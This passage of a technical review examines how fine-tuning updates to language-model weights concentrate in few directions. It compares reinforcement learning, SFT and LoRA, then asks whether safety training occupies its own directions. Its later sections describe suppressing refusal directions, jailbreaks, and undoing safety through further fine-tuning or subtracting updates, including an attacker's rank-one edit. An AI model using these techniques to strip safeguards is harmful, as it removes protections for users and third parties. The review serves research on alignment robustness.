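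The useful directions also seem to be those of the update rather than the trained matrix. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) compares the two in a method for combining checkpoints. Directions from the SVD of ΔW gave higher accuracy on all nine benchmarks than directions from the SVD of the trained weights.

### Why other training methods do worse

Cai and colleagues repeated the rank-one test on models trained in other ways, including distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. In offline distillation, the model being trained learns to copy answers that the stronger model wrote. In on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers and the stronger model supplies the training signal. The last three columns give accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.

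| Training method | Average norm of update | Top direction's share of norm | One direction | Top 50% of directions | Top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% | 88% | 93% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% | 80% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12% | 47% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 23% |

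Cai and colleagues conclude that low-rank structure is characteristic of reinforcement learning and absent after SFT and offline distillation. But the results in the one-direction column exactly follow the order of the updates from smallest to largest, not their order by concentration. The offline distillation update is more concentrated than the DPO update, yet its top direction recovers almost nothing.

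The rescaling probably contributes to this. An SFT model with a relative accuracy of 2.5% is almost certainly far worse than its base model, which scored 62% on the same problems after brief reinforcement learning. The single direction has therefore damaged the model rather than just failing to improve it. After rescaling, the SFT direction is about a thousand times as strong as the reinforcement learning direction. A fair comparison would match the sizes of the updates or test a range of strengths for each method.

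However, rescaling can't explain the last column. The weakest tenth of an update's directions normally holds around 1% of the energy or less, so removing those directions leaves almost nothing to rescale. Yet the SFT model lost more than half its accuracy when they were removed. This is hard to reconcile with Altaf's finding, described below, that a similar edit to another model had no measurable effect.

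### What a rank-one model loses

Ye and colleagues applied the rank-one restriction during training. They ran GRPO, but after every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled top direction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics. Both models earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems than with ordinary GRPO, but their accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower.

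Ye and colleagues interpret this as "implicit reward overfitting", meaning that the other directions raise the reward on training problems without helping the model solve new ones. That is a reasonable reading of the two runs, though repeatedly replacing the update may also lower the training reward by disrupting the model.

They then made rank-one versions of finished models and tested abilities other than mathematics. For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, 15 of 16 scores for instruction-following, general knowledge and safety fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The rank-one version of a fifth model scored higher than the original on three of the four tests. The original's training had included two stages of SFT, which may have damaged abilities that the rank-one version recovered.

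Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve these other abilities, but their scores also allow a different explanation. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 74.3% and its rank-one version scored 71.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model that Qwen2.5-7B-R1 started from, scored 74.6%. The rank-one version therefore did worse than a model with no update, so the strengthened direction must itself do some harm. In the full update, the other directions may offset that harm, or the top direction may be too weak to cause it. Testing the top direction alone at its original strength would help distinguish these two possibilities.

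### Can early training predict the final direction?

Cai and colleagues also claim that the top direction evolves almost linearly during training. Their AlphaRL method extrapolates the final update from early checkpoints. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DAPO averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks after 40% of training. Extrapolating from there raised the average to 53.3%, almost matching the 53.4% from complete training. With two other algorithms, the extrapolated models scored about two points below the fully trained ones.

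The evidence for linearity is weaker than these scores make it appear. It comes from a regression that relates the output direction u₁ at successive checkpoints to the model's accuracy. Each u₁ has thousands of coordinates, usually far more than there are checkpoints, so a close fit is easy to obtain. In a stricter test, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*) fitted straight lines to the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

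In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AlphaRL also scored lower on three of four models than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of steps. They do not dispute that the top direction matters. They found that its share of the summed singular values grows early in training, especially with LoRA. Their own method extrapolates the same direction with a small neural network instead of a straight line.

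### Cutting down an instruction-tuned update

Altaf edited the update that turns Qwen3-0.6B from a base model into an assistant. Random updates of the same size severely lowered the base model's score on GSM8K, and adding a random update to the assistant cut its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%.

The damage depends on which behaviour one tests, and perplexity alone would make the random updates look better than the real one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia, the random updates raised it from 18.1 to 33.1, while the real update raised it to 50.1 because an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well.

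Altaf then weakened the real update along some of its directions without changing the directions themselves. The first edit was Timber, which Wu and colleagues had proposed to improve instruction-tuned models. Timber uses the update's entropy effective rank as a cutoff and shrinks every direction below it. In this model, those are the weakest 17% of directions, which hold 1.1% of the energy. The second edit used stable rank as the cutoff, which left only about an eighth of the directions at full strength. As a control, Altaf shrank the whole update evenly to the same size as the update produced by the second edit.

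| Edit | Energy left at full strength | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, tail multiplied by 0.2 | 98.9% | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, tail multiplied by 0.5 | 98.9% | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff, tail multiplied by 0.5 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 0% | 65.8% | 87.8% |

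Timber had no detectable effect on GSM8K, and even shrinking more than half of the update's energy changed little. Shrinking all directions equally gave the best scores, so the size of the update mattered more here than which directions were shrunk.

On the first 300 problems, Altaf also deleted the weak directions completely. Deleting the 1.1% of energy below Timber's cutoff made no measurable difference. Deleting everything below the stable-rank cutoff, 59% of the energy, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. So keeping about an eighth of the directions, at their original strength, preserved most of the model's accuracy. But the base model was already good at these problems, so this doesn't mean those directions preserved most of the improvement.

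The advantage of even shrinking did not carry over to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points with even shrinking and by almost 5 with the stable-rank edit, though neither difference was statistically clear. Timber again changed accuracy by less than a point, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points on the same questions with a different test procedure.

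These results suggest a control for truncation experiments, which is to compare each truncated update with the full update scaled to the same size. Deleting directions makes the update smaller, and a smaller update can change the model's scores whichever directions are missing. Rescaling the truncated update restores its size but makes the remaining directions stronger than they were in the trained model, so an experimenter can't avoid both problems.

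### Compressing updates for storage

Researchers compressed fine-tuning updates for practical reasons before they used truncation to study behaviour. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the base weights once and a compressed ΔW for each version. Altaf traces the low-rank form of this method to Ryu and colleagues in 2023. In 2024, Delta-CoMe refined it by storing the leading singular vectors at higher precision than those with smaller singular values.

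BitDelta, another method from 2024, compresses the update without lowering its rank. It stores only the sign of each entry of ΔW and one scaling factor per matrix. Fine-tuned models kept most of their performance in this form. A matrix of signs usually has full rank, so BitDelta keeps a crude copy of every direction rather than an accurate copy of a few. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, one bit per entry takes as much memory as 128 directions in 16-bit precision. Good compression is therefore evidence that the update has redundant detail, but not that it is low-rank.

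Truncation can also fail when a few directions hold a large share of an update's energy. Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, fine-tuned SAM-3, a model that outlines objects in images, to mark structures in colon scans. The updates to its attention matrices had this concentrated energy. When the researchers rebuilt them from their leading directions, performance improved with each increase in rank but stayed below that of the fully fine-tuned model. They rebuilt only the attention updates, so changes elsewhere in the network may account for part of the gap.

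### Does a low-rank update learn as well?

Truncation tests an update that already exists, whereas training with LoRA tests whether a model can learn the task when its update must have low rank from the start. Biderman and colleagues, who measured high-rank updates from training on code, also made an early comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. As summarised in *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026), LoRA did worse on complex tasks such as writing code, but preserved more of the model's other skills and the diversity of its outputs.

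Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reached a more favourable conclusion in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under certain conditions:

- The dataset is small or medium-sized, or the training method is reinforcement learning.
- The adapters cover the feed-forward blocks as well as the attention matrices.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.
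- The batches are not too large.

LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results. In each training step, a layer normally needs three matrix multiplications of similar size: one to compute its output, one to pass the error back, and one to compute the gradient of its weights. LoRA avoids most of the third because it keeps the large matrices frozen.

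The limit on dataset size comes from the adapter's capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for its customers, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Schulman and colleagues attribute the limit on batch size to training a product of two matrices, which is harder than training one matrix directly, whatever the rank.

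Reinforcement learning needs little capacity because its rewards contain little information. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer, so one pass through 17,000 problems with eight answers each supplies at most 136,000 bits. Rank-one adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of an eight-billion-weight model have more than two million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

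Chen and colleagues provide a direct comparison for reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained four Qwen2.5 models for 400 steps, using LoRA at rank 64, and evaluated the two smaller models on two tests and the two larger ones on five.

| Model size | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.9% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 30.7% | 29.4% |
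| 7 billion | 19.1% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.8% | 27.7% | 27.0% |

LoRA comes close every time but is always slightly behind. The gaps are small enough that a different learning rate might close them.

### Measured rank as a guide to adapter rank

If the rank of a full fine-tuning update showed how many directions a task requires, one could use it to choose the LoRA rank. Iofinova and Alistarh tested this on a small language model whose knowledge they controlled completely. They trained the model, which had 31 million weights and matrices of rank at most 256, on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects. They then changed some of the facts with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and counted the directions that captured 95% of each full fine-tuning update.

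Changing a single fact produced an update with fewer than 40 such directions. Changing ten facts produced an update of much higher rank, even when all ten changed from the same old answer to the same new one. Yet LoRA at rank 32 could make the ten identical changes as well as the single one. Ten different changes needed a rank of at least 64, and raising the rank further made the model forget more of its other facts.

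The measured rank also depended on how much of the network could change. When Iofinova and Alistarh let full fine-tuning change only some layers, the rank of the larger edits fell, in some cases tenfold, and the model could still learn the new facts. With more layers available, training spread the change over more directions than it needed. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the rank of a full fine-tuning update is not a helpful guide to the LoRA rank. Their model is tiny and its facts are artificial, but a measure that fails in such a controlled setting is unlikely to be reliable for a large language model.

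### Why LoRA's success says little about full fine-tuning

Low-rank and high-rank updates can fit the same data. Suppose that a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix receives training inputs only from a 50-dimensional subspace, and let P be the projection onto that subspace. If some update ΔW produces the right outputs, then ΔW·P produces the same outputs on the training data and has rank at most 50. Adding any matrix N that sends the subspace to zero leaves those outputs unchanged, and N can have rank up to 950.

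LoRA at rank 50 can represent the first of these updates but usually not the second, which includes N. Full fine-tuning can represent both, and the optimiser determines which one it reaches. Plain gradient descent would not add N, because each step stays within the subspace spanned by the training inputs. Adam rescales each entry of the step separately, which can move the update outside that subspace. N doesn't affect the model's outputs on the training inputs but can change its response to new ones, so two updates with equal training scores may differ in what they make the model forget.

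In practice, LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different updates. On the colon scans, LoRA at rank 8 scored 0.865 for overlap with the correct outlines, slightly above the 0.860 from full fine-tuning. But Kazakov and colleagues found that full fine-tuning put 95% of the energy in its attention updates into the part of SAM-3 that draws the outline, while LoRA put 98% into the part that processes the image, so the LoRA update was not a compressed version of the full one.

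Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters on a language model with GRPO and compared each one with the top direction of the full update to the same matrix. The overall similarity was close to zero. The output directions agreed somewhat better than the input directions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the inputs varying more from one context to another.

Raising a LoRA adapter's rank does not make its update approach the full fine-tuning update, even when the rank is high enough to represent it. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa models with adapters from rank one up to the full width of the layers. The stable rank of the updates stayed within a narrow range as the permitted rank grew.

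When LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning, that also doesn't prove the task requires more directions than the adapter allows, because the learning rate, the batch size or the choice of layers could equally be the cause.

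## Whether safety training occupies its own directions in the weights

The experiments above mostly edited updates that taught mathematics or general instruction-following. Researchers have also searched for the directions that carry safety behaviour, usually a model's refusal of harmful requests. They make two claims. The first is that safety behaviour depends on few directions, so changing those is enough to stop refusals. The second is that those directions serve only safety, so changing them would leave the model's other abilities intact. The first can be true without the second, because the same few directions may also support other abilities.

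Defences that protect a "safety subspace" during later training depend on the second claim. Papers sometimes confuse the two claims. For example, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) among the works showing that safety occupies a very low-dimensional subspace, but Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues argue that no distinct safety subspace exists.

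### Early evidence that few directions matter

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined ΔW directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They worked mostly with a small model trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and whether it was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". Safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed null token.

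They then took the SVD of the update to one matrix in a late layer. For each leading direction they computed σᵢvᵢᵀa, which measures how strongly that direction responds to an incoming activation a. A few directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs, and hardly any responded to safe ones. The contrast was sharper after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Jailbreak prompts that succeeded in getting the model to comply also produced almost no response, which would explain why they worked. After safety fine-tuning, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in activations among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

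In Llama-2 and Llama-3, Jain and colleagues again found that activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. But for these models they compared the base versions with the released chat versions, so the difference includes everything the chat versions learned besides safety.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the whole weight matrices of two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated which weights and which directions mattered for refusals, then set aside those that also mattered for ordinary answers. This left under 3% of the weights, or under 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix. Deleting these stopped most refusals, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

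Guessing would score about 0.375 on those tests, so a fall to 0.5 is a substantial loss. But one of the best edits, which changed at most six ranks per matrix, raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from zero to 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58. At least in these models, some directions mattered for refusals but hardly at all for the other abilities tested.

Wei and colleagues found separate safety directions only after removing a large overlap with the directions needed for ordinary answers. When they deleted the single rank most important for refusals without first removing that overlap, accuracy fell to 0.38, about chance.

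The 100 ranks are also ranks of the weight matrix W, not of the update ΔW. So safety training could change every direction of a matrix even if the model's refusals depend on a few of them.

### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Suppressing that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

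The refusal direction is a direction in the activations and doesn't correspond to a rank of ΔW. Researchers can find it in a finished model without the weights from before safety training. Some of it may even predate that training, because a base model can already represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, and safety training may only connect that difference to a refusal.

A single activation direction can come from a weight update of any rank. Suppose that harmful requests differ from harmless ones, on average, by a vector h at the input of some layer. An update ΔW to that layer's weight matrix changes the average difference at its output by ΔWh, which is a single vector whatever the rank of ΔW. If ΔW is 0.1 times the 1000 × 1000 identity matrix, its rank is 1000, but it sends h to 0.1h. Conversely, later nonlinear layers can turn the single output direction of a rank-one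 update into changes along many directions.

Arditi and colleagues also report that a rank-one change to the weights can nearly eliminate refusals. They constructed that change themselves, so its rank is not evidence about the rank of the update that safety training made.

### Several directions for refusal

Later work found more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to connecting activations with training, because they compared the same model before and after training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreak prompts and fitted the linear map that best turned its old activations into the new ones. In every layer, the change was concentrated in a few directions. After supervised training, it was almost entirely in one direction in the first ten layers, and it was spread across the most directions around the twentieth.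 The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, while weaker ones responded to features such as fictional framing and role-play.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions in a model's activations that control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every nonnegative combination of the basis directions also controls refusal. They also found that two perpendicular directions need not be independent, since changing activations along one can change the activations along the other in later layers. Perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that two directions have separate functions.

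The same paper has some evidence that the original single direction may affect more than refusal. Suppressing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Suppressing a direction that Wollschläger and colleagues had optimised to limit side effects lowered the score to 56.7.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related failures to comply, including responses to incomplete requests and to tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Suppressing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete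 or impossible requests.

Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

### How sensitive refusals are to the weights

Guo and colleagues give newer evidence for the first claim, this time from the weights. Using 100 safety examples and 100 science questions, they measured how strongly small changes along different weight directions affect the probability of a given answer. In a model that had not yet had safety training, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers, counting only the top 64 directions in each block of weights. A separate estimate put the rank at 8 for safety and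 11 for science.

The difference might arise because refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, and similar responses would probably produce similar gradients whatever the subject. A comparison with equally repetitive harmless answers would help to settle this. Concentration is not distinctive of safety data either, since science answers show it too and alignment data left no characteristic spectrum in Altaf's experiments. Some theories nevertheless assume that safety is sensitive to only a few weight directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) do so in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* when they analyse how later training erodes safety.

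### Whether the directions serve safety alone

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the second claim on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. If alignment training had created a subspace reserved for safety, later harmful training should act mainly inside it and harmless training mainly outside it. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's, take the SVD of the difference, and keep its k leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U.
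2. Fine-tune the aligned model again, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. Call this second update Δ.
3. Keep only the part of Δ whose outputs lie along the chosen directions, which is PΔ with P = UUᵀ, and test the resulting model.

The share of energy that remains after step 3, ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², rose in proportion to k and was practically the same for mathematical and harmful updates. Replacing the alignment directions with random ones gave the same share, so by this measure neither update was concentrated in the alignment subspace.

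The edited models' behaviour did depend on which directions were kept. The table gives results for keeping half of all directions, chosen using either the alignment update or a random matrix. Mathematics scores are the share of GSM8K problems solved. Harmfulness scores are another language model's ratings of answers to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Maths, before → after full update | Alignment half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Alignment half | Random half |
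|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive along these directions to training in general, whether useful or harmful.

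They also say that the directions amplify both kinds of behaviour equally, but their numbers don't quite support this. On average, the alignment half preserved about 12 percentage points more of the gain in mathematics than the random half did, and about 24 points more of the rise in harmfulness. This difference is uncertain because the gains in mathematics are small and the scores are rounded. Still, some directions could matter more for safety than for mathematics without affecting only safety.

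Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so removing the alignment directions did not single out the harmful part of the update.

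Broader damage to the models does not seem to explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within about a point across all the edits, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests.

### Overlap between updates

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another, in case a safety subspace existed outside the leading alignment directions. For each update they took the fewest output directions that captured a chosen share of the energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the k₁ and k₂ directions from two updates, the overlap is

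‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. This baseline can be high because real updates have long tails. Capturing 90% of an update's energy can take half of all directions, and two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 0.5.

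The measure ignores the sign of an update, so it could detect a shared safety subspace even though alignment and harmful training push the model in opposite directions.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparisons, the mathematical and harmful updates were the most similar pair.

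Part of this may come from the experimental design, because the mathematical and harmful runs started from the same aligned model and used the same optimiser settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own training of the base model. Altaf's updates from different kinds of data also overlapped well above chance when they shared a starting model.

Ponkshe and colleagues also ran a comparison in which a shared starting point can't explain the overlap. They fine-tuned base models only on safe answers, then trained the resulting models on mathematics or harmful data. This time, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update.

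However, this safety training was not very effective. It lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official aligned version scores 1.74. For Llama 3.2 1B, it lowered the score from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the official version. Updates with so little effect on safety are a poor test of whether a safety subspace exists. The analysis gave the same pattern on a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with DPO on safety preferences.

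### Whether different data lead to the same weights

If a region of weights is reserved for safety, searches using different harmful requests should find largely the same region. Li, Su and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) by applying existing search methods, including the two weight-scoring methods of Wei and colleagues, to ten sets of harmful requests. For each method, they divided the number of components found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one.

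This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72 for methods that select individual weights, and between 0.48 and 0.62 for a method that selects whole rows or columns. Removing everything that also mattered for ordinary instructions lowered the ratios to 0.15–0.37 for individual weights and 0.14–0.19 for rows or columns. The parts that seemed specific to safety were thus the least consistent. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, describing safety as spread across directions and ranks.

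With ten sets, though, the ratio can be low even when the regions mostly overlap. Suppose that 80% of each region is common to all ten and the other 20% appears with only one set. The ratio is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. By the same calculation, a ratio of 0.16 is compatible with about two thirds of each region being common to all ten. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a check on the consistency of these methods, not as a refutation of the cases in which they worked.

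### Whether the findings conflict

Wei's and Ponkshe's groups agree on the most important safety directions. Deleting the top safety rank ruined the Llama-2 model's general accuracy, as one would expect if safety and other abilities share their strongest directions. Wei and colleagues found separate safety directions only after excluding the shared ones, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not do.

The apparent conflict with Jain and colleagues arises instead because the two groups studied different directions of the update. Jain's group studied the input directions, which determine which inputs activate the update, while Ponkshe's group compared the output directions, which determine where updates send their output. If a piece σuvᵀ has an input direction v that responds only to harmful requests and an output direction u that mathematical training also uses, it looks specific to safety in Jain's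 test and shared in Ponkshe's, and both results are correct.

Activation overlap also does not measure control over refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations for mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, 5,000 of each. The harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. But suppose that mathematics and harmful prompts both produce activations with energy 100, spread evenly over the same 50 directions, and that harmful prompts add a fixed shift of size 1 along a 51st. The same 50 directions capture 99% of the energy for each kind of prompt, so the overlap is 1, even though the 51st direction separates the two kinds perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that serves only safety.

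Safety may also have its own features that the SVD mixes with others. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper proves, under its own assumptions, that these features can identify the safety-related subspace with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original activations directly always leaves some error.

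The evidence therefore supports the first claim well, as a claim about which interventions can stop refusals. The second claim fails for the leading directions of the updates tested so far. A smaller set of directions mainly for safety could still exist, because comparisons of leading directions would miss it if it held little of the update's energy. A direct test would apply Wei's separation to ΔW instead of W, on both the input and output sides, and in models other than Llama-2.

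## Why further fine-tuning erodes safety, and what rank has to do with it

Safety training can be fragile even if no directions in weight space are specific to it. Someone with access to a model's weights can undo the training by subtracting the safety update or by fine-tuning the model again. The update's rank hardly matters for subtraction. Most of the evidence on further fine-tuning is compatible with a safety update of any rank, although low rank is a popular explanation for why safety erodes.

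### Subtracting the update

If the weights from before safety training are public, subtracting the safety update ΔW from the safety-trained weights W recovers them exactly, whatever the rank of ΔW. This achieves little by itself, because anyone could download the earlier weights instead.

Subtraction is more useful for removing one behaviour while keeping the rest. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of editing in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting update from the original model, which then produced less toxic text and stayed about as fluent. Subtracting a safety update should weaken refusals in the same way.

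*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtracting a task's fine-tuning update can remove the task in a simplified setting, where a transformer sorts inputs into two classes and the other tasks are unrelated to the removed one or contradict it. The result holds for both full updates and their low-rank approximations.

Rank does matter if the developer keeps the original weights private, because someone with several models fine-tuned from those weights by exactly low-rank updates can recover them.

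### How much safety further training removes

Further training doesn't have to preserve the earlier weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues tested Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that even common, harmless datasets weakened the models' refusals, though less than harmful data did.

In 2026, Guo and colleagues measured the effect on newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and counted how often the models then complied with harmful requests. They also tested versions that they had given extra safety training before the fine-tuning.

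| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 75% | 2% | 71% | 45% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 86% | 25% | 75% | 59% |
| with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 60% | 11% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 64% | 5% | 58% | 9% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72% | 0.1% | 69% | 21% |
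| with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 68% | 3% | 58% | 17% |

When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, Llama's compliance rate was lower than with random examples in five of six comparisons. But it was still between 53% and 71%, so a few examples that conflict strongly with safety can't explain the whole effect.

Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while general ability declined only mildly, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. After 100 examples, Qwen's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 74% to 70%, while Llama's fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of Llama's loss of safety may therefore be part of broader damage to the model.

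In Springer and colleagues' experiments, the effect of harmless data depended heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but raised that of Llama 3.2 3B only from 1.11 to 1.38. Llama's score fell slightly, to 1.10, after LoRA training on either the mathematics problems or dialogue summaries, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

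The strongest counter-evidence comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them after every pass through the data. Harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes and then fell. Both eight-billion-weight models ended about as harmful as they had started, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Practitioners normally keep the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, which was usually the last one, so tests after a few training steps may exaggerate the risk.

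Some of the apparent harm came from how safety was measured. After training on multiple-choice questions, models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only LoRA, so their results don't contradict the collapse that Guo and colleagues found after full fine-tuning.

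### The argument from adapter rank

LoRA fine-tuning does far more damage to safety when the data are harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates of 72–79% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after such training. This shows that some low-rank update can erase refusals, but it doesn't establish that safety training was itself a low-rank update.

A full-rank safety update can be just as vulnerable. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that safety training adds ΔW = 0.1 I to a 1000 × 1000 matrix, where I is the identity matrix, and that harmful requests differ from harmless ones by a vector h. An attacker adds the rank-one update

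E = −0.1 · hhᵀ / ‖h‖².

Then (ΔW + E)h = 0, so the safety update no longer affects the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The combined update still has rank 999, and E has only a thousandth of ΔW's energy.

A low-rank update can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA training on harmful requests paired with safe answers cut the success rate of unseen jailbreaks to near zero, with little loss of general ability. As with other tasks, this doesn't mean that full fine-tuning would produce a low-rank update.

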